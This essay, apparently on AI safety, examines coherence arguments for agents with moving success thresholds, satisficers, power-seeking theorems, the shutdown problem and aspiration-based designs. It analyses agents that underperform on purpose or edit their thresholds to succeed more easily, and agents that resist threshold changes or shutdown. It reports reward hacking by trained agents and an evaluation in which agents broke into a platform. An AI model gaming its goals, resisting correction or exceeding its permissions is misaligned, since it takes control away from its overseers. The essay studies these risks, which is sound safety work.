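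In a comment on Grace's essay, Ngo objected that nobody has satisfactorily explained what preferences inside a real system would be, apart from its behaviour. He compared expected utility to a video game character's health points. One can prove theorems about health points, and real people do die if they suffer enough damage, but a doctor who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make little progress. This objection is serious for a large neural network, but less serious for a system whose designers have written in a threshold and an adaptation rule, since they can see exactly how the threshold affects the system's choices.

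Shah and Grace disagreed less than it first seemed. Shah accepted that a system with weak or conflicting goals may come under pressure to pursue them more consistently. He was questioning an earlier step in the argument, from being intelligent to having any goals at all. A system with a moving threshold already has a goal, which is to get results that are good enough, so Grace's argument does apply to it.

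### Who has to say what the outcomes are

Both sides face the same dilemma in choosing how finely to describe outcomes. If outcomes may include every detail of a history, a coherence argument can't show that a moving threshold, or anything else, is incoherent. If outcomes are only final sums of money, the argument can show that an agent that pays to go back is incoherent. But this assumes that the agent cares about money and not about clearing its threshold, and what the agent cares about is the question in dispute.

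Wentworth and Lorell accept that coherence is always relative to some choice of outcomes. A favourable reviewer of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* similarly says that what counts as self-defeating depends on what your goals are about. Defenders add that the choice is often obvious in practice. Even a bacterium has to use limited resources efficiently to find food, so a theory that predicts how it will use them can turn out to be wrong. Shah agrees that coherence arguments have content once we make such assumptions about a particular system, but doubts that they do when all we know about a future AI is that it will be intelligent.

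One could try to fill this gap by looking at how developers train AI systems. In a 2026 discussion of Shah's essay, a defender of the original argument said that reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results, would remove preferences for going round in circles. As evidence, the defender cited a break-in that July at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. The defender said that agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too disorganised to manage it. Another participant called this a perfectly good argument but replied that it relied on a separate premise about training that earlier versions had left out.

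The reply seems right to me. The break-in is good evidence that capable agents are not like the twitching robot, but it isn't evidence against a moving threshold, because an agent that wants to clear a threshold can also plan and carry out an attack to do so. Training also removes only what its rewards penalise. Developers who reward a system for its final profit will tend to discourage it from paying twice to end up where it began, but rewarding it for matching its own recent average may encourage the kind of preference that a description in terms of profit leaves out.

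I think anyone who makes a prediction bears the burden of proof. Someone who predicts that capable AI won't have moving thresholds needs evidence about what such systems will care about, and the axioms don't provide it. Bales suggests looking at present training methods or a tendency towards simple goals, but adds that once we know that much about a system's goals, the knowledge may be more useful than the expected-utility model itself. Someone who defends a particular system by saying that it has the preference u is also making a prediction, and needs evidence beyond the trades that u is supposed to justify.

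This is easier to test in software than in people. A developer can save a copy of the system, change only the stored threshold, and offer both copies the same choices. The developer can also tell a copy which threshold will apply when the result arrives and see whether it chooses differently now. This information should change the choices of an agent with the preference u, but not those of an agent that judges everything by its present threshold.

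## What redescription implies for AI systems with bounded goals

An AI system whose task is to earn as much money as possible always has a use for more. If its task is to earn at least 10, it could stop at 10. Some AI researchers therefore hope to build systems with bounded goals, which are goals that can be fully met at a limited level. That level will often have to change. For example, the number of apples a household needs this week depends on how many it has left.

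People who defend such a system may be claiming that its goal is coherent, that the goal will last as the system grows more capable, or that the system is safe. Redescription supports only the first claim. If the threshold is part of the outcome, a system with a moving threshold can satisfy the axioms, so critics can't object that it must give up its goal to avoid a sure loss. But the system may still interfere with its own threshold or do harm in trying to reach it, and redescription can make interference more likely.

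The function u(x, a) from the running example would be strictly bounded without the term 0.01x, which makes more money slightly better at every level.

### Paying to be satisfied with less

Suppose an agent has a result of 8 and a threshold of 10. Before the result is evaluated, the agent can give up 1 unit to lower its threshold to 5.

| How the agent judges | Refuse | Pay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
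| Fixed preference u, by the threshold in force at the end | 0.08 | 1.07 | Pays |
| Changing preferences, by the present threshold of 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | Refuses |

The agent with the preference u ends up with less money but succeeds. On the changing-preference reading, the agent considers only that 7 is less than 8 and that both fall short of 10. Without the 0.01x term, the first agent still pays, because it gains 1, and the second is indifferent as long as the fee has no other drawback.

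The agent with u would pay up to 3 for a threshold of 5. If it could choose any threshold, it would pay almost 100, because it values a success as much as 100 units of money. By u, a debt of 91 with a threshold of −91 is worth 0.09, which is better than the 0.08 it gets by keeping its 8 units and failing. The system would then have achieved its goal, but a developer who wanted at least 10 would be left with a large debt.

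Redescription causes this behaviour because it makes the threshold part of the outcome, and so one more thing the agent can improve. An agent can't gain by changing a threshold that is only a standard for judging results. Including the threshold in the outcome is also what protected the agent from the trader, since an agent with u takes its future threshold into account when it decides whether to accept an offer.

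The agent can influence its threshold without access to its own settings, because the adaptation rule ties the threshold to the agent's results. Suppose it starts with a threshold of 10, averages the threshold with each new result, and can expect results of 20, 12 and 12. It may throw away part of the first result to keep the threshold from rising above 12.

| First result | Later thresholds | Total by u | Total by the starting threshold |
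|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15, then 13.5 | 1.44 | 3.44 |
| 14, after throwing away 6 | 12, then 12 | 3.38 | 3.38 |

The agent does much better under u if it throws away 6 units, because it then succeeds three times instead of once. Factory managers whose targets depend on last year's output have a similar reason to produce less than they could. An agent that judged everything by its starting threshold would keep all 20 units.

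Developers may also want to raise a system's threshold, and either kind of agent might resist. An agent with u would give something up to avoid losing a success, just as it would pay the trader who threatened to raise its threshold. An agent with changing preferences that holds a sure 12 can foresee that it would swap the 12 for the gamble G if its threshold rose to 15. By its present threshold of 10, that swap would be a loss, so it too would give something up to prevent the change.

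### Whether the goal would last

The best-known argument that bounded goals won't last is Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). It defines a satisficer as an agent that is content once its expected utility reaches a certain level. For example, an agent that values paperclips and has a target of 9 is content once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten. Armstrong compares a world containing an agent that maximises U with one where an otherwise identical agent only satisfices:

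E(U, given a maximiser) ≥ E(U, given a satisficer)

The inequality holds because the maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility, while the satisficer sometimes takes another. If an agent can rewrite itself, becoming a maximiser may therefore be an easy way to reach its target. Armstrong concludes that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximisers unless their designers have very carefully ruled this out.

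Armstrong argues that nothing stops a satisficer already above its target from becoming a maximiser, even if it has no reason to. Becoming a maximiser also meets the target, and the definition doesn't specify how the agent chooses between two satisfactory actions. A commenter on the essay gives an example where the agent does have a reason. Sally, who has a target of 9, is about to enter a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down for 10. As a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected result is 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser she would take the 10 and expect exactly 9, so she rewrites herself as one before the toss.

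Sally would not need to rewrite herself if she could choose a whole strategy in advance and stick to it. She would plan to refuse the 9, as a maximiser would, but when several strategies met her target, she could still choose among them.

Another commenter's reply is very close to redescription. Armstrong's satisficer has a utility function that always rises with the number of paperclips, and the target is not part of that function. If the target is built into the function, so that utility stops rising at 9 paperclips, the agent gains nothing by wanting more. If utility is 1 between 8 and 11 paperclips and 0 elsewhere, the agent would strictly prefer not to become a paperclip maximiser. Armstrong accepts this but points out that such an agent already maximises a bounded utility function.

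An agent with u likewise has no reason to become a maximiser, because it already maximises the expected value of u. Such an agent can still go to extremes. Armstrong mentions that a maximiser with bounded utility might obsessively count its paperclips to check that they are all there. Raising the chance of success from 99 to 99.9 per cent is worth 0.009 under u, so the agent would spend up to 0.9 units of its own money to do it. Without the term 0.01x, it would spend everything it had above the threshold. Neither version limits how much of other people's money the agent would spend.

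Armstrong's inequality also suggests that an agent with the preference u would keep it, since no successor does better by u than one that maximises u. But u does not include the adaptation rule. If the agent could edit that rule, it would replace it with one that kept the threshold low. An agent with changing preferences would prefer to freeze the threshold at its current level, so that its later choices fit its present standard. On either reading, the designers' moving threshold might therefore disappear once the system could rewrite the rule, even though neither agent need violate the axioms.

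A system could also leave itself unchanged and build a maximiser to do the work. One commenter on Armstrong's essay thinks this is the more serious problem, because the maximiser might keep gathering resources after the original system was satisfied.

### Power and the description of outcomes

Many arguments about dangerous AI rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that some things, such as staying switched on or having more resources, are useful for almost any goal. The AI researcher Alexander Turner proved several theorems about when this holds, and whether it does depends heavily on what counts as an outcome.

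In one of Turner's examples, an agent sees a grid of black and white pixels and flips one pixel at each of 50 steps. If it flips the first pixel at the start, it "dies", and nothing it does later affects what it sees. Turner takes any utility function and considers all the variants that assign the same utilities to the outcomes in a different order. The results for a grid of only four pixels are as follows.

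| What utility depends on | Outcomes after dying | Outcomes after staying alive | Variants that favour staying alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 16 | At least 16 in 17 |
| Everything the agent sees | 1 | More than 10²⁹ | All but about one in 10²⁹ |
| Everything it sees and does | More than 10²⁹ | More than 10²⁹ | No general tendency |

The first two results hold because the best of many outcomes usually beats a single one. In the last case, every sequence of actions is a different outcome, even when the actions have no effect. Dying then leaves as many outcomes available as staying alive, so as many variants favour dying as favour staying alive. Turner remarks that the best behaviour for a random function of this kind tends to look like random twitching.

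Saying that a system has a preference over histories is therefore not very informative. The tendency to stay alive is stronger than it is with preferences over final states if the histories contain only the system's observations, but it disappears if they also contain its actions. A preference over a final holding and a stored threshold counts as a preference over final states.

Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that an agent can tend to seek power without maximising anything. Its decision procedure only has to be retargetable, meaning roughly that we can redirect it from one outcome to others by changing its settings. Their simplest example uses Pac-Man, where the player either is killed by a ghost or survives to eat a cherry or an apple. Suppose the utilities of these three outcomes are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A maximiser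 survives in four of the six possible orders. A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5 is certain to survive in two orders and has an even chance in the other four. If all six orders are equally likely, both agents survive two times in three, so lowering the threshold from 10 to 5 doesn't make survival any less likely.

These theorems count possible utility functions, but developers do not choose one at random. Turner later wrote that the result about histories was mathematically correct but had no practical relevance, because it treated the reward used in training as the trained system's goal. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but warns that the claim may not help much with prediction, partly because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they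 give.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the usual arguments leave out two steps. First, an agent may not pursue power even if power would help it achieve a goal, because its other goals may count against doing so. Thorstad's example is that money would help him in many ways, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it. Second, an agent that does pursue power may not pursue enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad holds that neither informal arguments nor theorems like Turner's show that it would.

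A bounded goal makes the last step harder to establish, because extra resources become less useful once success is nearly certain. But it doesn't rule out great harm, since reaching even a modest threshold might require something people want to prevent. A critic of bounded designs gives the example of a system whose goal is to make only a few trillion paperclips. If people would shut the system down for trying, eliminating them might be the surest way to reach that goal.

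How a system combines its results over time also matters. Suppose an agent with a threshold of 10 expects a result of 10 in each of the next three periods, and adds up the values u assigns to them. Continuing is worth 3.30, while being switched off after the first period is worth only 1.10. The agent therefore has a strong reason to stay switched on, although its goal in each period is modest. If it cared about its average value per period instead, it would be indifferent between continuing and being switched off.

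Another remedy is to train agents not to prefer longer histories. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an experiment from the same year by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, which builds on Thornley's work. They train agents to prefer one history to another only when both are the same length. The agents collect coins on a grid and can press buttons to make the game last longer. The training method, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories, gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. Cullen and colleagues score an agent as more neutral the closer it comes to making every available length equally likely, and as more useful the closer it comes to collecting the most coins possible for whatever length it gets.

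An agent with this pattern of preferences has a preferential gap between a long game and a short one, so it violates completeness. Developers may therefore have good reason to give up completeness, one of the axioms that redescription was meant to save. The experiment addresses one source of resistance to shutdown, but it does not test whether an agent would change its own standard of success. The neutrality score also measures what an agent does on the grid, which it could do out of habit without having any lasting preference.

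### Preferences about actions

If any behaviour is coherent under some description, the axioms are useless for predicting what an AI system will do. But this helps someone designing a system, because any safe behaviour is also coherent under some description.

In *Consequentialism & corrigibility*, Byrnes separates preferences over future states of the world from all other kinds, and notes that the usual coherence argument starts from the first kind. Corrigibility is a system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. A system with preferences only over future states will tend to treat a human's attempt to switch it off as an obstacle, unless being switched off serves its goal. A system can also have preferences about how it behaves along the way, for its own sake.

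Suppose a trading system maximises profit, including by making illegal trades. We can define a second system that gets a utility of 1 for copying the first when the first would trade legally, 1 for making no trade when it would not, and 0 for anything else. The second system satisfies the axioms and makes nearly as much money if few profitable trades are illegal. Chess programs similarly choose only among legal moves, and they play far better than any human without trying to tamper with the opponent's clock.

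A designer could protect a threshold in the same way, by assigning 0 to any history in which the agent directly edits its threshold and letting u determine the value of the rest. The agent with a result of 8 would then refuse to edit its threshold downward, since refusing is worth 0.08 and editing is worth 0. But it could still throw away 6 units to keep its next threshold down, because doing so follows the adaptation rule and involves no direct edit. To prevent this, the designer would also have to forbid deliberate underperformance, which is much harder to define than an edit to a stored number.

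Judging each result by the threshold in force when the user set the task has a similar limitation. The agent can't change a past threshold, so editing the current one gains it nothing on this task. But if it also cares about later tasks, it still has a reason to do badly now so that its next target is easier.

It is also hard to train a system to follow rules. Developers can measure a trading system's profit every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. They could train an unrestricted system first and then train another to imitate it within the rules, but that would take two training runs, and the first system might be dangerous. Some rules, such as one against deceiving people, are hard to enforce because a capable system may deceive the people who check. No one knows how to ensure that a system keeps caring about a rule once it can revise its own preferences.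 People see some rules as part of who they are and others as a nuisance, and a trained system might treat its rules either way.

### Targets without a utility function

The SatisfIA project's *Aspiration-based designs 1: informal introduction* (2024) argues that it may be impossible to write down an objective that would be safe to maximise. The project, which grew out of work by Jobst Heitzig and a colleague, instead gives an agent an "aspiration", a constraint on what should happen. The agent updates this constraint after good or bad luck.

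In the simplest version, the agent tries to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a target. *Aspiration-based designs 2: formal framework, basic algorithm* illustrates this with a household robot that has to buy 2.5 apples on average. The robot can stay at home, walk to the market, or take a bus that has a two-thirds chance of getting there in time. At the market it can buy three or six apples. The robot first calculates the lowest and highest expected number of apples that each action allows.

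| Action | Feasible range | Target if the robot takes this action |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | 0 to 0 | 0 |
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |

The target for each action is the point in its range closest to 2.5. The robot then picks one action whose target is at most 2.5 and one whose target is at least 2.5, and chooses between them at random with probabilities that make the average target 2.5. For example, it can walk with a probability of five sixths and otherwise stay at home. It can also take the bus, because 2.5 is within the range for that action. This target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the robot reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75. If the bus is late, its new target is 0. The robot has a two-thirds chance of reaching the market, so its average target is still 2.5.

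The general proof applies the same reasoning backwards from the end of the task. If the original target is feasible and the agent predicts the effects of its actions correctly, the expected total equals the target.

The robot's target has moved only to reflect what remains to be done, like the acceptance price in Simon's appendix. The household also sets a new target each week, at 21 + (5 − x), where x is the number of apples left. The target is 23 if 3 apples are left and 17 if 9 are left, so in both cases the household expects to have 26 apples after the trip. We can describe its moving target as a fixed goal without supposing that anyone enjoys meeting targets.

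In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) extend the method to several quantities at once. For example, a user might ask for ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, at no more than €1 each. The agent never combines these quantities into a single score. They prove that the method still meets any feasible aspiration in expectation, and that most of the computation grows manageably with the size of the problem. After running tests in small random environments, they conjecture that the number of starting policies the method needs grows in proportion to the number of quantities.

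An aspiration such as "at least 9" makes the agent a satisficer at first. But the method can narrow the aspiration during the task, so that it later excludes the highest results still possible. Dima and colleagues conclude that their agent avoids maximisation in more situations than an ordinary satisficer would.

This kind of agent isn't coherent in the usual sense. If it aspires to an average of 2.5 apples, it rejects a sure 0 and a sure 5 but accepts a 50% chance of each. This violates independence, which doesn't allow a mixture to be better than both of its parts. We could remove the violation by including in each outcome the lottery it came from, but the guarantee doesn't depend on this redescription because it concerns the decision procedure, not a utility function. This part of the case for the design therefore doesn't depend on the first claim about bounded goals.

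The guarantee doesn't ensure safety either. *Aspiration-based designs 2* points out that an agent could also meet its target by choosing at random, at the start, whether to maximise or minimise. The robot would then get six apples with probability 5/12 and none otherwise, which averages 2.5. If the task were to restore the earth's temperature to its pre-industrial level, the same method might cause either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect.

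SatisfIA therefore uses the remaining freedom of choice to favour safer actions. One measure Dima and colleagues propose is how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to, or if something inside it failed. Another is how far its behaviour departs from a default, such as what people usually do in the same task. They advise against minimising any of these measures outright, since that would bring back the problems of optimisation. Instead, the agent would choose at random, with safer actions more likely.

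It is unclear how well this would work in a powerful system. The proofs assume a finite world that never returns to an earlier state, and an agent that knows the probabilities. SatisfIA's approach also calls for developers to write the decision procedure by hand, because training might turn it into a maximiser. This rules out a single large neural network that learns to choose its own actions. The project leaves aside the possibility that the agent could cause other agents to maximise something, which is the problem of the helper again.

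In the project's models, the agent is separate from its environment, so no action can edit the aspiration stored in its memory. On a real computer, an action might be able to edit it. The agent wouldn't gain anything by lowering its aspiration, because it doesn't value meeting the aspiration. But it wouldn't necessarily have a reason to avoid such an edit, so a designer would have to rule out these edits or make them very unlikely.

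### Training a threshold and testing it

A developer who trains a system to meet a moving threshold might not know which preference the system has learned. If no choice in training affects the threshold, an agent with u and an agent that judges by its present threshold get the same reward, and the training gives no reason to expect one more than the other.

Some trained agents have already done something similar to lowering the threshold. Thorstad describes one that was rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another learned to open chests with keys when keys were scarce, but when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad points out that these were very simple systems, though the agents that broke into Hugging Face were not. He adds that a language model can explain why such behaviour would be a mistake.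 When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer more quickly, it refused for sensible moral reasons. That is some evidence about what the model understands, but less about what an agent will do over a long task.

If the threshold is a number in memory, a developer can compare copies of a system with different settings, and can also offer a single system a direct choice between outcomes with different thresholds. For example, the system could choose between a result of 8 with the threshold left at 10 and a result of 7 with the threshold lowered to 5. People often can't make such a choice, so their preferences of this kind are often non-practical. The possibility of offering an AI system this choice is an inference from how such systems could be built, and the SatisfIA project has not tested it.

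If the system pays for the lower threshold, the developer should check that it doesn't just prefer low thresholds for their own sake. With a result of 12 and a threshold of 10, an agent with u has already succeeded, so it should refuse to pay 1 for a threshold of 5. When the agent has failed, the most it will pay to lower the threshold enough to succeed shows how much it values a success.

The test is harder to run on a large neural network, which may not store its standard of success in any one place. A developer could state the threshold in the instructions, but the system might then follow them without any preference for success. Where the threshold is a stored number, it would be sensible to run the test on a copy and, if the copy gives something up to control the number, to deny the working system permission to edit it.
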